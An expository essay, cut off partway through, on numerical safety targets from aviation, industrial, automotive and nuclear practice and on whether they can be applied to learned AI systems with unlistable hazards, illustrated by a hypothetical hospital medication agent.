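# Maximum-probability safety targets for AI systems whose hazards cannot be listed in advance

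## What a numerical safety target requires

A numerical safety target is an upper limit on how often a harmful event may happen. Regulators and engineers set such limits for aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and other machinery that can kill people, and they make the limits stricter for worse harms. Some limits are very low. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a processor for urban trains whose probability of failure must be less than $10^{-12}$ per hour, and an American air traffic control computer that may be out of service for no more than three seconds a year.

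Engineers usually work towards a maximum-probability safety target by listing the ways a system can fail, estimating how often each will happen, and adding up the estimates. The total leaves out any failure missing from the list. Nobody knows how to write a complete list for a system that learns its behaviour from data, so it is unclear whether a numerical target for such a system can be meaningful, and whether anyone could tell if the system had met it.

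### Harm, hazard and risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from international safety standards. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) would widen this to include violations of other things people value, such as mobility or legality. For AI systems, harm should also include damage to institutions, such as a hospital whose staff can no longer trust its records, even if no patient is harmed.

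Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm (*hazard*, 2013). High voltage is a typical example, but OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, also counts processes and activities as hazards. A behaviour could therefore count too, such as a program mixing up two patients' records.

*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. The EU's AI Act defines it the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*). People often confuse hazard with risk, which is easy to do in French. Electropedia's *risk* (2013) notes that *risque* can mean either.

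A hazard can exist for years without hurting anyone. Nolte and colleagues trace the steps from hazard to harm for an automated car. Bad braking is a latent hazard. It becomes a hazardous event only when a pedestrian is nearby, and it ends in harm only if nothing brings the situation back under control. The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the fault appears, how long the car drives in places where the fault matters, and how often a person or system can still prevent the harm.

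Calculating with this chain requires four more terms. A *failure mode* is a particular way a system does something it should not, or fails to do what it should. A *failure rate* is the number of failures per unit of use, such as an hour, a demand or a task. *Exposure* is the amount of use over which one counts failures, such as hours, miles or tasks. A *severity class* is a range of harm, such as "one death" or "many deaths", with its own limit.

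### From a rate per task to events per year

In this hypothetical example, an AI agent handles 10 million medication and scheduling requests a day for a large group of hospitals. Staff type requests in ordinary language, and the agent looks up the patient's record, places drug orders and books appointments.

Ten million requests a day come to 3.65 billion a year. Suppose the agent orders a wrong dose once in a million requests. That sounds like an excellent record, and it produces ten wrong doses a day, or 3,650 a year. Suppose further that pharmacists and nurses catch 99 of every 100 wrong doses, and that one in ten of those they miss causes a serious injury. Then

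$$3.65 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-2} \times 10^{-1} = 3.65$$

serious injuries a year. Per request, the rate of serious injury is one in a billion. If the hospitals wanted no more than one such injury in ten years, they would need a rate of about $2.7 \times 10^{-11}$ per request.

The figure of 3.65 serious injuries a year is an average, so it doesn't show how the injuries are clustered. If they occur independently, the chance of a year without any is about 2.6 percent. But all the hospitals use the same agent, so one fault could affect them all on the same morning. A single day with 365 serious injuries once a century would give the same average, and 99 years in 100 would have none. Most people would not regard these as the same situation, which is one reason to set limits for severity classes as well as a yearly total.

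The unit needs some thought as well. Littlewood and Strigini describe several:

- a rate of failures over time, for a system that continuously controls something dangerous;
- a probability of failure on demand, for a safety system that acts only in an emergency, such as the one that shuts down a reactor;
- a probability of getting through a whole mission without failure;
- availability, for a system whose outages do damage in proportion to their length.

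Choosing among these measures takes judgment. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour for flight-control electronics, because failures are most likely to endanger an aircraft at take-off and landing. For the hospital agent, much of the danger plausibly comes at admission and discharge, when a patient's list of drugs changes, so a rate per hospital stay might fit better than a rate per request. Outages would need their own limit, and total minutes lost might be the wrong measure. Littlewood and Strigini observe that in air traffic control, many short outages are probably more dangerous than a few long ones.

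A failure rate also depends on where and how a system is used. Littlewood and Strigini stress that the reliability of the same program varies considerably from one user to another, because different users give it different inputs. The probability distribution of the inputs that a system receives in real use is its *operational profile*. If the hospital agent is moved from adult wards to a children's hospital, where doses depend on body weight, its failure rate may change even though its software has not. A target therefore has to name an *operating domain*, the conditions and uses for which someone claims that the system is safe. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) similarly requires any claim that software is dependable to be explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

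A usable target for the agent might then be that, on adult wards in the member hospitals, no more than one request in ten billion leads to a serious injury. At the agent's volume, that is about one injury every 2.7 years.

### Stating a target, meeting it, and showing that a system meets it

Anyone can state a numerical safety target, but the agent may not meet it, and there may be no way to find out whether it does. Littlewood and Strigini divide the problem into specifying a level of dependability, designing a system that achieves it, and validating the system, which means gaining confidence that it has achieved that level.

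The separation matters because a system may be safe enough without anyone being able to prove it. Littlewood and Strigini take seriously the fear that engineers now build systems whose requirements nobody could validate, even if the systems met them. They still think such requirements can be meaningful. For instance, a limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour for critical avionics leaves about a one in ten chance of a single failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which they consider a reasonable target. They also think it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements where engineers treat all the other risks numerically. A number nobody can check could become a formality, so Littlewood and Strigini insist on a rigorous demonstration that the system meets it. Most of their paper is about how far the available methods fall short of providing one.

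Stating a target is also hard, partly because it requires deciding how much harm to accept, which depends on what the system replaces. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of robotic surgery, human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could already reduce the risk. The hospitals in the dosing example would have to find out how many wrong doses their staff order now.

The other part is technical. The hospitals care about injuries, but the developers need a target error rate for the agent. Littlewood and Strigini say that getting from one to the other requires a model of the larger system, with the probability of each of the computer's failure modes and the chance that it leads to an accident. Building that model requires a list of failure modes. The calculation above assumed that staff catch 99 percent of wrong doses. If the agent also sometimes drops orders, pharmacists'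 checks will not catch this, because they check only the orders they receive. If the agent drops one order per million requests, nobody notices, and one dropped order in ten causes a serious injury, the result is 365 serious injuries a year, a hundred times as many as before. A team that had listed only wrong doses would have given the developers a target error rate that was far too high, even though it looked strict.

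Showing that a system meets its target also requires a level of confidence, because we can rarely be certain that a failure rate is below some limit $p$. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue for treating this confidence formally. In the statement "we are 95 percent sure that the rate is below one in ten billion", the claim is the limit on the rate and the confidence is 95 percent. A very strict limit held with little confidence may be worth less than a modest one that is nearly certain. Much of the doubt comes from gaps in knowledge rather than from chance, so Bishop and colleagues expect these arguments to keep relying on expert judgment. Testing can raise confidence, but it becomes impractical well before rates as low as one in ten billion.

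### Why learned systems resist listing

Numerical safety targets are already hard to apply to ordinary software. A mechanical engineer can, within limits, choose how reliable a part will be, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a software designer has very little power to do so. Programs fail because of design mistakes, they often do jobs that no earlier system did, and their outputs can change sharply when the input barely changes. If a sound beam holds ten tonnes, an engineer can conclude that it will hold nine, but a program that handles a 10 mg dose correctly may still fail at 9 mg.

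A conventional program normally comes with a written specification, and engineers designed each of its parts for a purpose. Someone looking for failure modes can go through the specification and the parts and ask how each could go wrong.

A *learned system* is one whose behaviour comes more from training on data than from rules written by engineers. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, makes the same distinction between machine-learning components, whose behaviour comes from data, and classical algorithms, whose behaviour comes from instructions. It covers only supervised learning, in which developers supply inputs with the right answers and a procedure adjusts the component's numerical parameters until its outputs come close to those answers. The hospital agent is a harder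 case than those the paper covers. It would probably be built on a large language model, which developers train on huge amounts of text and then adjust with further examples and feedback.

The training data stand in for a specification, often because nobody could write one. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a system that detects pedestrians. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Using "person" instead only leads to the dictionary's definition "human", which a camera system can't apply. They concede that any definition outside mathematics has this problem, but say it is worst in the fields where machine learning does well. They conclude that engineers must treat the dataset as part of the specification. However, a dataset can also introduce behaviour that nobody intended, and they list identifying such behaviour as an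 open problem. In the hospital, every nurse knows what an urgent request is, but an agent that learned from past requests might have learned that urgent ones come in capital letters.

An analyst also cannot assess a language model part by part. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) includes failure mode and effects analysis among the classical techniques. This method breaks a system into elements and examines how each could fail and what would follow. A pump has a function, so an engineer knows what it means for the pump to fail. But a training procedure sets a language model's billions of parameters together, and no engineer decides what any one of them is for. Researchers can sometimes work out afterwards what a group of parameters contributes, but this falls far short of a list of parts and their functions.

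The range of inputs is also open-ended. Nolte and colleagues describe automated vehicles as operating in a practically open world, where developers cannot foresee every scenario. Hospital staff can likewise type anything into the agent, including abbreviations used on only one ward. Ziosi and colleagues add that what a general-purpose system can do depends on the prompt, its tools and the other software around it, so the same model may have different failure modes in two hospitals. Extreme caution does not solve the problem. Nolte and colleagues note that overly cautious cars sacrifice mobility. Similarly, an agent that passed every unusual request to a human would be of little use and would delay treatment.

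Finally, the system changes. Delseny and colleagues consider only components that finish learning before they enter service, which keeps the behaviour fixed while a version is in use. The AI Act's definition of an AI system also allows for systems that adapt after deployment, and even a frozen model is eventually replaced. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and that there is no bound on how much worse a bad repair can make things. Retraining may alter most of a model's parameters at once, so a list of failure modes for one version of the agent may be wrong for the next.

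### Three kinds of ignorance

Even if the agent's developers draw up a list of hazards, they may lack a probability for some of them. For example, they may know that the agent might confuse hydroxyzine, for itching and anxiety, with hydralazine, for high blood pressure, because the names are similar, but not know how often it will. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, calls doubt about the numbers that go into a risk model *parameter uncertainty*, and analysts can express it as a range of possible rates. Analysts can still be surprised by an event they had considered and dismissed as too improbable to happen. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, counts such events among his "black swans", or surprising extreme events.

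A foreseeable hazard may also be missing from the list. When the clocks go back in autumn, 1:30 a.m. occurs twice, and an agent that schedules a dose for that time may order it twice. Any night nurse could have told the developers this. Aven calls this an "unknown known", meaning that the analysts lack the knowledge but other people have it. The remedy is to consult a larger and more varied group of people.

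That leaves hazards that nobody could have described beforehand. Giving an example means describing the hazard, so a true example is possible only in hindsight. For instance, after retraining, the agent might halve the doses of patients whose notes came through one make of scanner, because of a pattern in the data that no person had ever noticed. Asking more nurses would not have helped with this hazard, as it would have with the clock change. Both are *unenumerated hazards*, meaning that they are not on any list when someone sets the target or approves the system.

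The NRC uses the term *completeness uncertainty* for doubt about whatever a risk model leaves out. If analysts know what they have left out, they can do a bounding analysis, in which they make pessimistic assumptions about the missing item and check that it still adds little to the total risk. This is impossible for unknown omissions, so the NRC relies on other methods for them, such as safety margins. Ziosi and colleagues list identifying unprecedented events among the unsolved problems of AI risk management.

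How much people can foresee depends partly on how specifically they describe it. "The agent gives a patient the wrong treatment" is an obvious hazard that covers the confused drug names, the dropped order, the double dose and the scanner, but no one would have thought of "the agent halves doses for notes from one make of scanner". A list of broad hazards can be complete, but it is of little use to an engineer because it does not show where the failure would start or which check would catch it.

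## How a severity class is given a maximum probability

Regulators can decide how rare a harmful event must be by looking at past accidents, at other risks people already run, or at the system that the new one would replace. Civil aviation started from past accidents and concluded that, on a large passenger aircraft, a failure that would kill several people should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

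### Severity classes in aviation

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, sorts *failure conditions* into five severity classes. A failure condition is a state that affects the aircraft or people, such as a loss of all braking, regardless of which faults caused it. Each class has a maximum probability, stated in words and as a number.

| Class | Aircraft | Passengers and others | Flight crew | Maximum probability | Average per flight hour, on the order of |
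|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No effect | Inconvenience | No effect | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or capabilities | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work | Probable | $10^{-3}$ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or capabilities | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort or significantly more work | Remote | $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins or capabilities | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Too distressed or busy to be reliable | Extremely remote | $10^{-7}$ |
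| Catastrophic | Normally lost | Two or more deaths | Death or incapacitation | Extremely improbable | $10^{-9}$ |

The figure for minor conditions is only for reference, and manufacturers need not calculate it. The most severe conditions must be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects one to occur in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type.

The hourly figure is an average, which analysts calculate by dividing the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. This average could understate a danger that exists only at landing. On ten-hour flights, a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour would allow one landing failure in 100 million landings, because the average would include nine or more hours without the danger. In such cases, the FAA therefore applies the limit to the whole flight,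 as if it lasted one hour.

The two strictest limits are also somewhat flexible. A calculated value up to three times the stated number can still count as "on the order of" it, and the agency may accept higher values in individual cases, because data on component failures are seldom precise.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA traces the numbers to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The European regulator's text, EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, sets out the same derivation:

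1. Serious accidents with operational and airframe-related causes had happened about once per million flight hours, or $10^{-6}$ per hour.
2. About 10 percent of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which makes $10^{-7}$ per hour.
3. New designs should do no worse, so all the system failures in a new aircraft together should cause a serious accident no more than $10^{-7}$ times per hour.
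4. An aircraft has about 100 potential failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and each gets an equal share of the total.

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are rough. According to the FAA, the British authority only "roughly estimated" the 10 percent. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a different history, in which aircraft systems had been causing four accidents per ten million hours and the regulators chose one per ten million because they wanted an improvement. So it is unclear whether regulators originally wanted manufacturers to match the past accident rate or to cut it to a quarter, although the target is the same in both accounts.

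The division by 100 gives each system's engineers a fixed share of the total to work to, so those who design the brakes can check their work without waiting for those who design the rudder. EASA explains that nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the total of $10^{-7}$ until someone has analysed all its systems together numerically. The Concorde standard had only this total for catastrophic conditions, and the British authority found during certification that adding up every hazard was onerous and not very practical.

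In Littlewood and Strigini's example of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a single condition at its limit has only about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophic accident. If 100 conditions were all exactly at their limits, the same fleet would have about ten such accidents on average. The FAA states that its figures are not accident rates it aims for or expects.

### The revision of August 2024

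The FAA's current guidance, which replaced a 1988 version, kept the maximum probabilities used since Concorde but made "hazardous" a separate class, as it already was in Europe. *System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from the JAA, the European authorities that preceded EASA, called a condition catastrophic if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The new American guidance defines the catastrophic class by deaths, although it normally still includes conditions that prevent a safe landing.

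A larger change concerns *latent failures*, which nobody notices when they happen. The rule behind the revision, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), states that the earlier regulations did not prevent the agency from certifying an aircraft with a latent failure that needed only one more failure to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that a backup valve is broken, unnoticed, on one aircraft in ten, and that the main valve fails once in 100 million hours. The combined probability is $10^{-1} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{-9}$ per hour, which meets the limit even though a tenth of the fleet is flying with only one working valve.

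Manufacturers must now eliminate such latent failures where practical, and otherwise keep them as brief as they can. EASA, whose rules the FAA set out to match, adds conditions if two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show that more redundancy is impractical, that the remaining failure is remote, and that the hidden failures have a combined probability of no more than one in 1,000. The probability of the broken backup valve would be 100 times that limit.

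MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* argues that the agency rewrote its instructions for calculating the average probability per flight hour so badly that no manufacturer could follow them as published. For example, one formula contains an index that is never assigned a value.

### The divisor is a count of hazards

The last step of the derivation causes trouble for a system whose hazards nobody can list. The problem can be put as an argument:

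1. The limit on each catastrophic condition is a share of a limit on their total, $T$.
2. With equal shares, the limit on each of $N$ conditions is $T/N$.
3. If there are really more than $N$ conditions, each of them can meet its limit while the total exceeds $T$.
4. For a learned system, nobody knows how many hazards there are, or even a number that they can't exceed.
5. Therefore nobody can choose a limit per hazard and know that it keeps the total below $T$.

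Miscounting the conditions can make a large difference. An aircraft with 1,000 catastrophic conditions at $10^{-9}$ per hour each would have a total of $10^{-6}$ per hour. That equals the historical rate of serious accidents from all causes that the derivation started from, and is ten times the part of that rate that came from systems.

Dividing the target by the number of hazards on the list doesn't help either. The hospital agent's target is one serious injury in ten billion requests. If the developers list 50 hazards, each gets a limit of $2 \times 10^{-12}$ per request. If they search harder and list 500, each gets $2 \times 10^{-13}$, which is ten times stricter, so a team can get looser limits by ending its search early. The developers can also change the count by redrawing the categories, since "wrong dose" could be one hazard or a separate hazard for every drug in the pharmacy.

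The best reply is that 100 was a convention, not a count. EASA and the JAA both say that the number was assumed "arbitrarily", and the FAA calls the hundred conditions theoretical. The FAA says it kept the old limits because aircraft designed under them have proved acceptably safe in service. On this view, the first premise is historically accurate but doesn't justify the limit today, so a regulator could set $10^{-9}$ for every hazard of a learned system without estimating how many there are.

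For aircraft, this reply seems largely right, because decades of flying now support the number better than its derivation did. But the FAA credits the safety record to fail-safe design and engineering judgment as well as to the numbers, and that record does not support using $10^{-9}$ for a hospital agent. The convention also puts no limit on hazards missing from the list, since nobody calculates a probability for them.

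Another defence in aviation is to count effects rather than causes. Analysts start from what the aircraft has to do and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. The FAA notes that the failure conditions they find at this level do not depend on how the systems are built. A device that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind, may contain complicated software, but it can fail in only a few ways that matter to a pilot. It can give a false alert, give misleading information or stop predicting.

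The hospital agent's developers could likewise list only broad effects, such as wrong, missing or late orders. Unknown hazards would then no longer affect the divisor, but they would still affect the estimates, because estimating how often orders will be wrong means allowing for every cause, including the scanner nobody thought of. The developers might as well limit the total frequency of each class of harm and drop the shares.

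### Software and people are outside the calculation

Aviation does not apply $10^{-9}$ to errors in ordinary software, which is a further difficulty for anyone who wants to apply it to a learned system. The JAA's reason was that it is not feasible to assess how many errors, or what kinds, remain in software after design and testing. The current American definitions still distinguish failures, which are events that stop a part from working as intended, from errors, such as mistakes in the requirements or the code, which may cause failures. The FAA applies numerical probabilities only to hazards it calls "statistically controllable".

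For design mistakes, regulators rely on *development assurance*, which is planned work to find and correct errors during development. The worse the possible effect of an error, the more rigorous this work must be. Aviation standards use five levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic condition down to E for software with no effect on safety. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. The objectives include tracing requirements, reviewing code and measuring how much of the code the tests run. None of them specifies a failure rate, and experts disagree about whether rigorous development is evidence of a low failure rate.

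The probabilities also leave out human error, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on errors by pilots or maintenance staff. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response does not overload the crew, analysts may assume that the crew will respond correctly. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the system or the task. The hospital calculation used the kind of figure that aviation regulators decline to use, since it assumed that pharmacists and nurses catch 99 of every 100 wrong doses.

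Meeting the maximum probability is not sufficient even for hardware. A single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, and with rare exceptions engineers must assume that any single failure will happen, however improbable. The FAA adds that a calculated probability of $10^{-9}$ does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

This makes aviation a weaker precedent for learned systems than its famous number suggests. The power supplies in the hospital agent's computers could be given a maximum probability of failure. But the agent's wrong doses would come mostly from what it learned in training, which is much closer to a design error than to a worn part. For these mistakes, aviation practice would require a level of rigour in development but would not set a maximum probability.

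### Industrial plants and cars

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gets its numbers from the accident that a system is meant to prevent. Suppose that a chemical reactor overheats once in ten years and would kill a worker each time if nothing intervened, and that the company will tolerate one such death in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail no more often than

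$$\frac{1/20{,}000}{1/10} = 5 \times 10^{-4}$$

per demand, or once in 2,000 emergencies. The standard groups such targets into four *safety integrity levels*:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
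| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The reactor's shutdown system needs level 3. Engineers use the rate per demand for a function that is needed no more than once a year, and the hourly rate for one that is needed more often or all the time. The method avoids dividing by a number of hazards, but it starts from one accident that somebody has already identified. Engineers have to repeat the calculation for each other way the reactor could kill people, and they can't do it for a way that nobody has thought of.

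Car makers use a relative of this standard, ISO 26262. For each hazardous event, they grade how severe the injuries could be, how often the driving situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. These grades give a level from A to D. For a level D safety goal, such as "the car must not steer by itself", the rate of violations from random hardware failures should be below $10^{-8}$ per operating hour. The figure is $10^{-7}$ for levels B and C, though it is only a recommendation for B. Level A has none. According to a note in the standard, the figures have no absolute significance but are useful for comparing a new design with existing ones.

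An hourly limit can allow many failures across a whole fleet. If 100 million cars each run for 300 hours a year, they total 30 billion hours, and a single level D goal at its limit would fail about 300 times a year. Most of those failures might hurt nobody. Still, the limit is ten times looser than the one for a catastrophic condition in aviation, and it applies to far more hours.

Both standards handle software much as aviation does. The numerical targets are for random hardware failures, and the level determines which methods engineers should use against mistakes in design and code.

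### Nuclear limits and who bears the risk

Nuclear regulators start from the risk to the people exposed. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its targets relative to the other risks people face. For an average person close to a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people in the wider area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

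Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 when the commission adopted the policy in 1986, so the first objective comes to about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per person per year. The percentage was a choice, like aviation's 100, and many industry commenters had argued for 1 percent. Taken literally, the objective also loosens if the roads become more dangerous, even if the reactor has not changed. The policy was not a regulation, but it influenced later decisions, such as which improvements the commission required at existing plants.

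The risk of death for someone living near a nuclear reactor is hard to calculate because it depends on the weather, evacuation and many other factors. Regulators therefore often use the frequency of severe damage to the reactor core as a stand-in. The NRC (2000) reports that its advisory committee had proposed two years earlier to make this frequency a fundamental goal, set at one in 10,000 per reactor per year.

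Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses two levels for the yearly risk that an accident at a nuclear site kills a given member of the public nearby. It treats a risk above one in 10,000 as unacceptable in principle. Below one in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and inspectors normally won't press for further improvements. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

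These schemes limit different things:

| Scheme | The limit applies to | Who bears the risk | Unit | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | One catastrophic failure condition | Mainly people on board | Flight hour | $10^{-9}$ |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | One safety function | Workers and neighbours | Hour, if in continuous use | $10^{-8}$ |
| ISO 26262, level D | Hardware behind one safety goal | Road users, in or out of the car | Operating hour | $10^{-8}$ |
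| US nuclear policy | Prompt deaths from reactor accidents | Average person close to the plant | Year | About $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| UK nuclear regulator | Deaths from accidents at one site | Individual member of the public nearby | Year | $10^{-4}$ unacceptable, $10^{-6}$ broadly acceptable |

Ranking them by the last column would be a mistake. A pilot who flies 900 hours a year in an aircraft that just meets aviation's total of $10^{-7}$ per hour runs a yearly risk of about 9 in 100,000 from system failures. That is close to the level the British regulator would call unacceptable for someone who lives near a reactor. A passenger who flies 20 hours a year runs a yearly risk of 2 in a million. The pilot chose the job and is paid for it, but a plant's neighbours may have had no say, which is one reason to set stricter limits for them.

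The nuclear limits also need no divisor, because they apply to a person's total risk from the plant. They stay well defined even if some hazards are unknown. But to show that a plant meets them, an operator must still add up the risks from the different ways an accident could happen, so leaving out a hazard makes the estimate too low.

For the hospital agent, the choice of unit determines whom the limit protects. A limit per request allows more injuries as the agent handles more requests. A limit per patient per year would protect someone with a chronic illness, who may need hundreds of orders, as strictly as someone who needs two.

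### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk does not distinguish between 100 accidents that kill one person each and one accident that kills 100. Aviation's table similarly applies the same $10^{-9}$ limit in its most severe class whether a failure would kill two people or 400.

Regulators who want finer distinctions can use a *frequency-number curve*, usually called an F-N curve. For each number of deaths $N$, the curve shows the yearly frequency $F$ of accidents that kill at least $N$ people. Both axes are logarithmic. The regulator draws a limit line, typically of the form

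$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{a}}$$

and the whole curve should stay below it. The constant $C$ sets the overall strictness, and the exponent $a$ sets how fast the limit tightens as accidents get larger.

With $a = 1$, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. At a plant exactly on such a line, accidents that kill 10 to 100 people would cause as many expected deaths as those that kill 100 to 1,000. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested one point on a line of this kind, where accidents that kill 50 or more people should happen less than once in 5,000 years. The Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites uses $a = 2$, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer. This builds in an aversion to large accidents. The guideline allows accidents with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, and those with 100 or more only once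 in ten million years.

The case for this aversion is that a disaster does more damage than the same number of separate deaths. It can overwhelm hospitals, empty a town or destroy trust in an institution that people need. The case against it is that each victim loses as much either way. If a regulator spends money on preventing rare disasters when the same money would prevent more deaths in ordinary accidents, more people die. A reasonable compromise is to count the wider damage as a separate harm instead of giving each death in a disaster extra weight.

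An F-N curve can also plot injuries instead of deaths. It would distinguish a hospital agent that injures 365 people on one day in a century from one that injures three or four every year, and with $a = 2$ the limit on the rare disaster would be far stricter.

### As low as reasonably practicable, and no worse than before

A fixed limit gives an operator no reason to improve a system that already meets it. British safety law therefore also requires operators to reduce risks *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. The principle goes back to a Court of Appeal judgment of 1949 about a coal miner killed when a mine roadway collapsed. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

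This favours safety. Suppose that a second check on the agent's orders would prevent one death over the life of the system, and that the authorities value preventing it at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would justify spending up to £2 million on the check. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the hospitals would have to pay up to £6 million. Operators can apply ALARP to each hazard as they find it, so it does not depend on how many hazards there are. But they cannot weigh the cost of a precaution against a hazard they don't know about, unless the precaution is a general safeguard, such as a human check on every order.

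Other criteria compare a new system with an old one. French railways use the principle *globalement au moins aussi bon*, under which a new system must be, overall, at least as safe as the existing one. In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving said that authorities should approve automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a *positive balance of risks*. According to EASA, aviation's absolute number also began as a comparison, because new aircraft were to have no more accidents from system failures than old ones.

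Relative criteria suit systems with unlisted hazards quite well. Injuries in a trial count against the agent whether or not anyone foresaw their cause, so the comparison doesn't need a list of hazards or a divisor. It does need a fair baseline that comes from the same kind of wards and patients and includes unreported injuries.

Risk can also fall "overall" while rising for some groups. An automated car that halved the number of road deaths but killed more cyclists would have a positive balance of risks, and cyclists could reasonably object. An agent might likewise injure fewer patients than the staff do while concentrating its mistakes on children. The hospitals could require that no group does worse than before, but each group has fewer injuries to count, so it takes longer to find out whether the agent meets the requirement.

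## How hazards are identified, and how many remain unlisted

To show that a system meets most of these limits, engineers must first find out what could go wrong with it. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) report in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* that industry uses more than 100 techniques for this, though analysts regularly apply only a few. Four well-known techniques are easiest to compare when applied to the same task.

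Suppose a doctor types "start gent, bed 12, usual dose" into the hospital agent. "Gent" is gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and hearing, and a safe dose depends on the patient's weight and kidney function. The agent has to identify the patient in bed 12, look up their weight and latest blood results, calculate a dose and place the order. A pharmacist then checks the order, and a nurse gives the drug.

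### Failure modes and fault trees

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) goes through a system part by part, so it needs a description of those parts. For the gentamicin order, it might show that the patient database could return a weight from two years ago, or that the ordering system could time out and send the order twice.

Analysts then usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and detectability, and multiply the three scores to decide which failures to address first. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains why this arithmetic is unsound. The scores are only ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. A failure with severity 3 and probability 8 gets the same product as one with severity 8 and probability 3, if both are equally detectable. These products can't replace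 the probabilities that a numerical target needs.

When the analysts reach the language model, they can treat it as one part and list its bad outputs, such as an order for the wrong patient, drug or dose, or no order at all. They can't break the model down further, so they will know that the agent might order ten times the right dose, but not which messages would make it do so.

*Fault tree analysis* works in the opposite direction. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner trace it to Bell Laboratories, which developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. It needs a design description and one harmful event that has already been named. Analysts ask what could cause the event, join the causes with "and" or "or", and repeat the question for each cause until they reach basic events, which they don't need to break down further. They then look for the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of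 basic events that are enough to cause the harm.

In the fault tree for a gentamicin overdose, a single typing error can be a cut set by itself. At the top of the tree, an overdose requires the agent to order too much and both the pharmacist and the nurse to miss it. But if someone has typed the patient's weight as 85 kg instead of 58 kg, the agent calculates the dose from 85, the pharmacist checks it against 85, and the nurse gives a dose that agrees with the chart. The patient then gets about 47% more than the right dose. Multiplying the probabilities of the three failures as if they were independent would badly underestimate the risk.

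The fault tree's branch for the agent's own mistakes ends at "the agent misreads the request". A team that has measured how often this happens can enter the rate and still use the tree for calculation. But the tree doesn't show why the agent misreads requests, and because the analysis starts from a named event, it won't reveal a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

### Guidewords and control loops

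Chemical engineers developed *hazard and operability studies* (HAZOP) for process plants. A team states what each step should do, then applies a fixed set of guidewords to that intention to think of ways the step could deviate.

| Guideword | Possible deviation in the gentamicin order |
|---|---|
| No | The agent confirms the request but places no order |
| More | The dose is ten times too high |
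| Less | The dose is too low to treat the infection |
| As well as | The patient's previous antibiotic continues alongside the new one |
| Part of | The order leaves out the blood test that should follow |
| Reverse | The agent stops the patient's gentamicin instead of starting it |
| Other than | The order goes to the patient who left bed 12 this morning |
| Late | The agent schedules the first dose for tomorrow |

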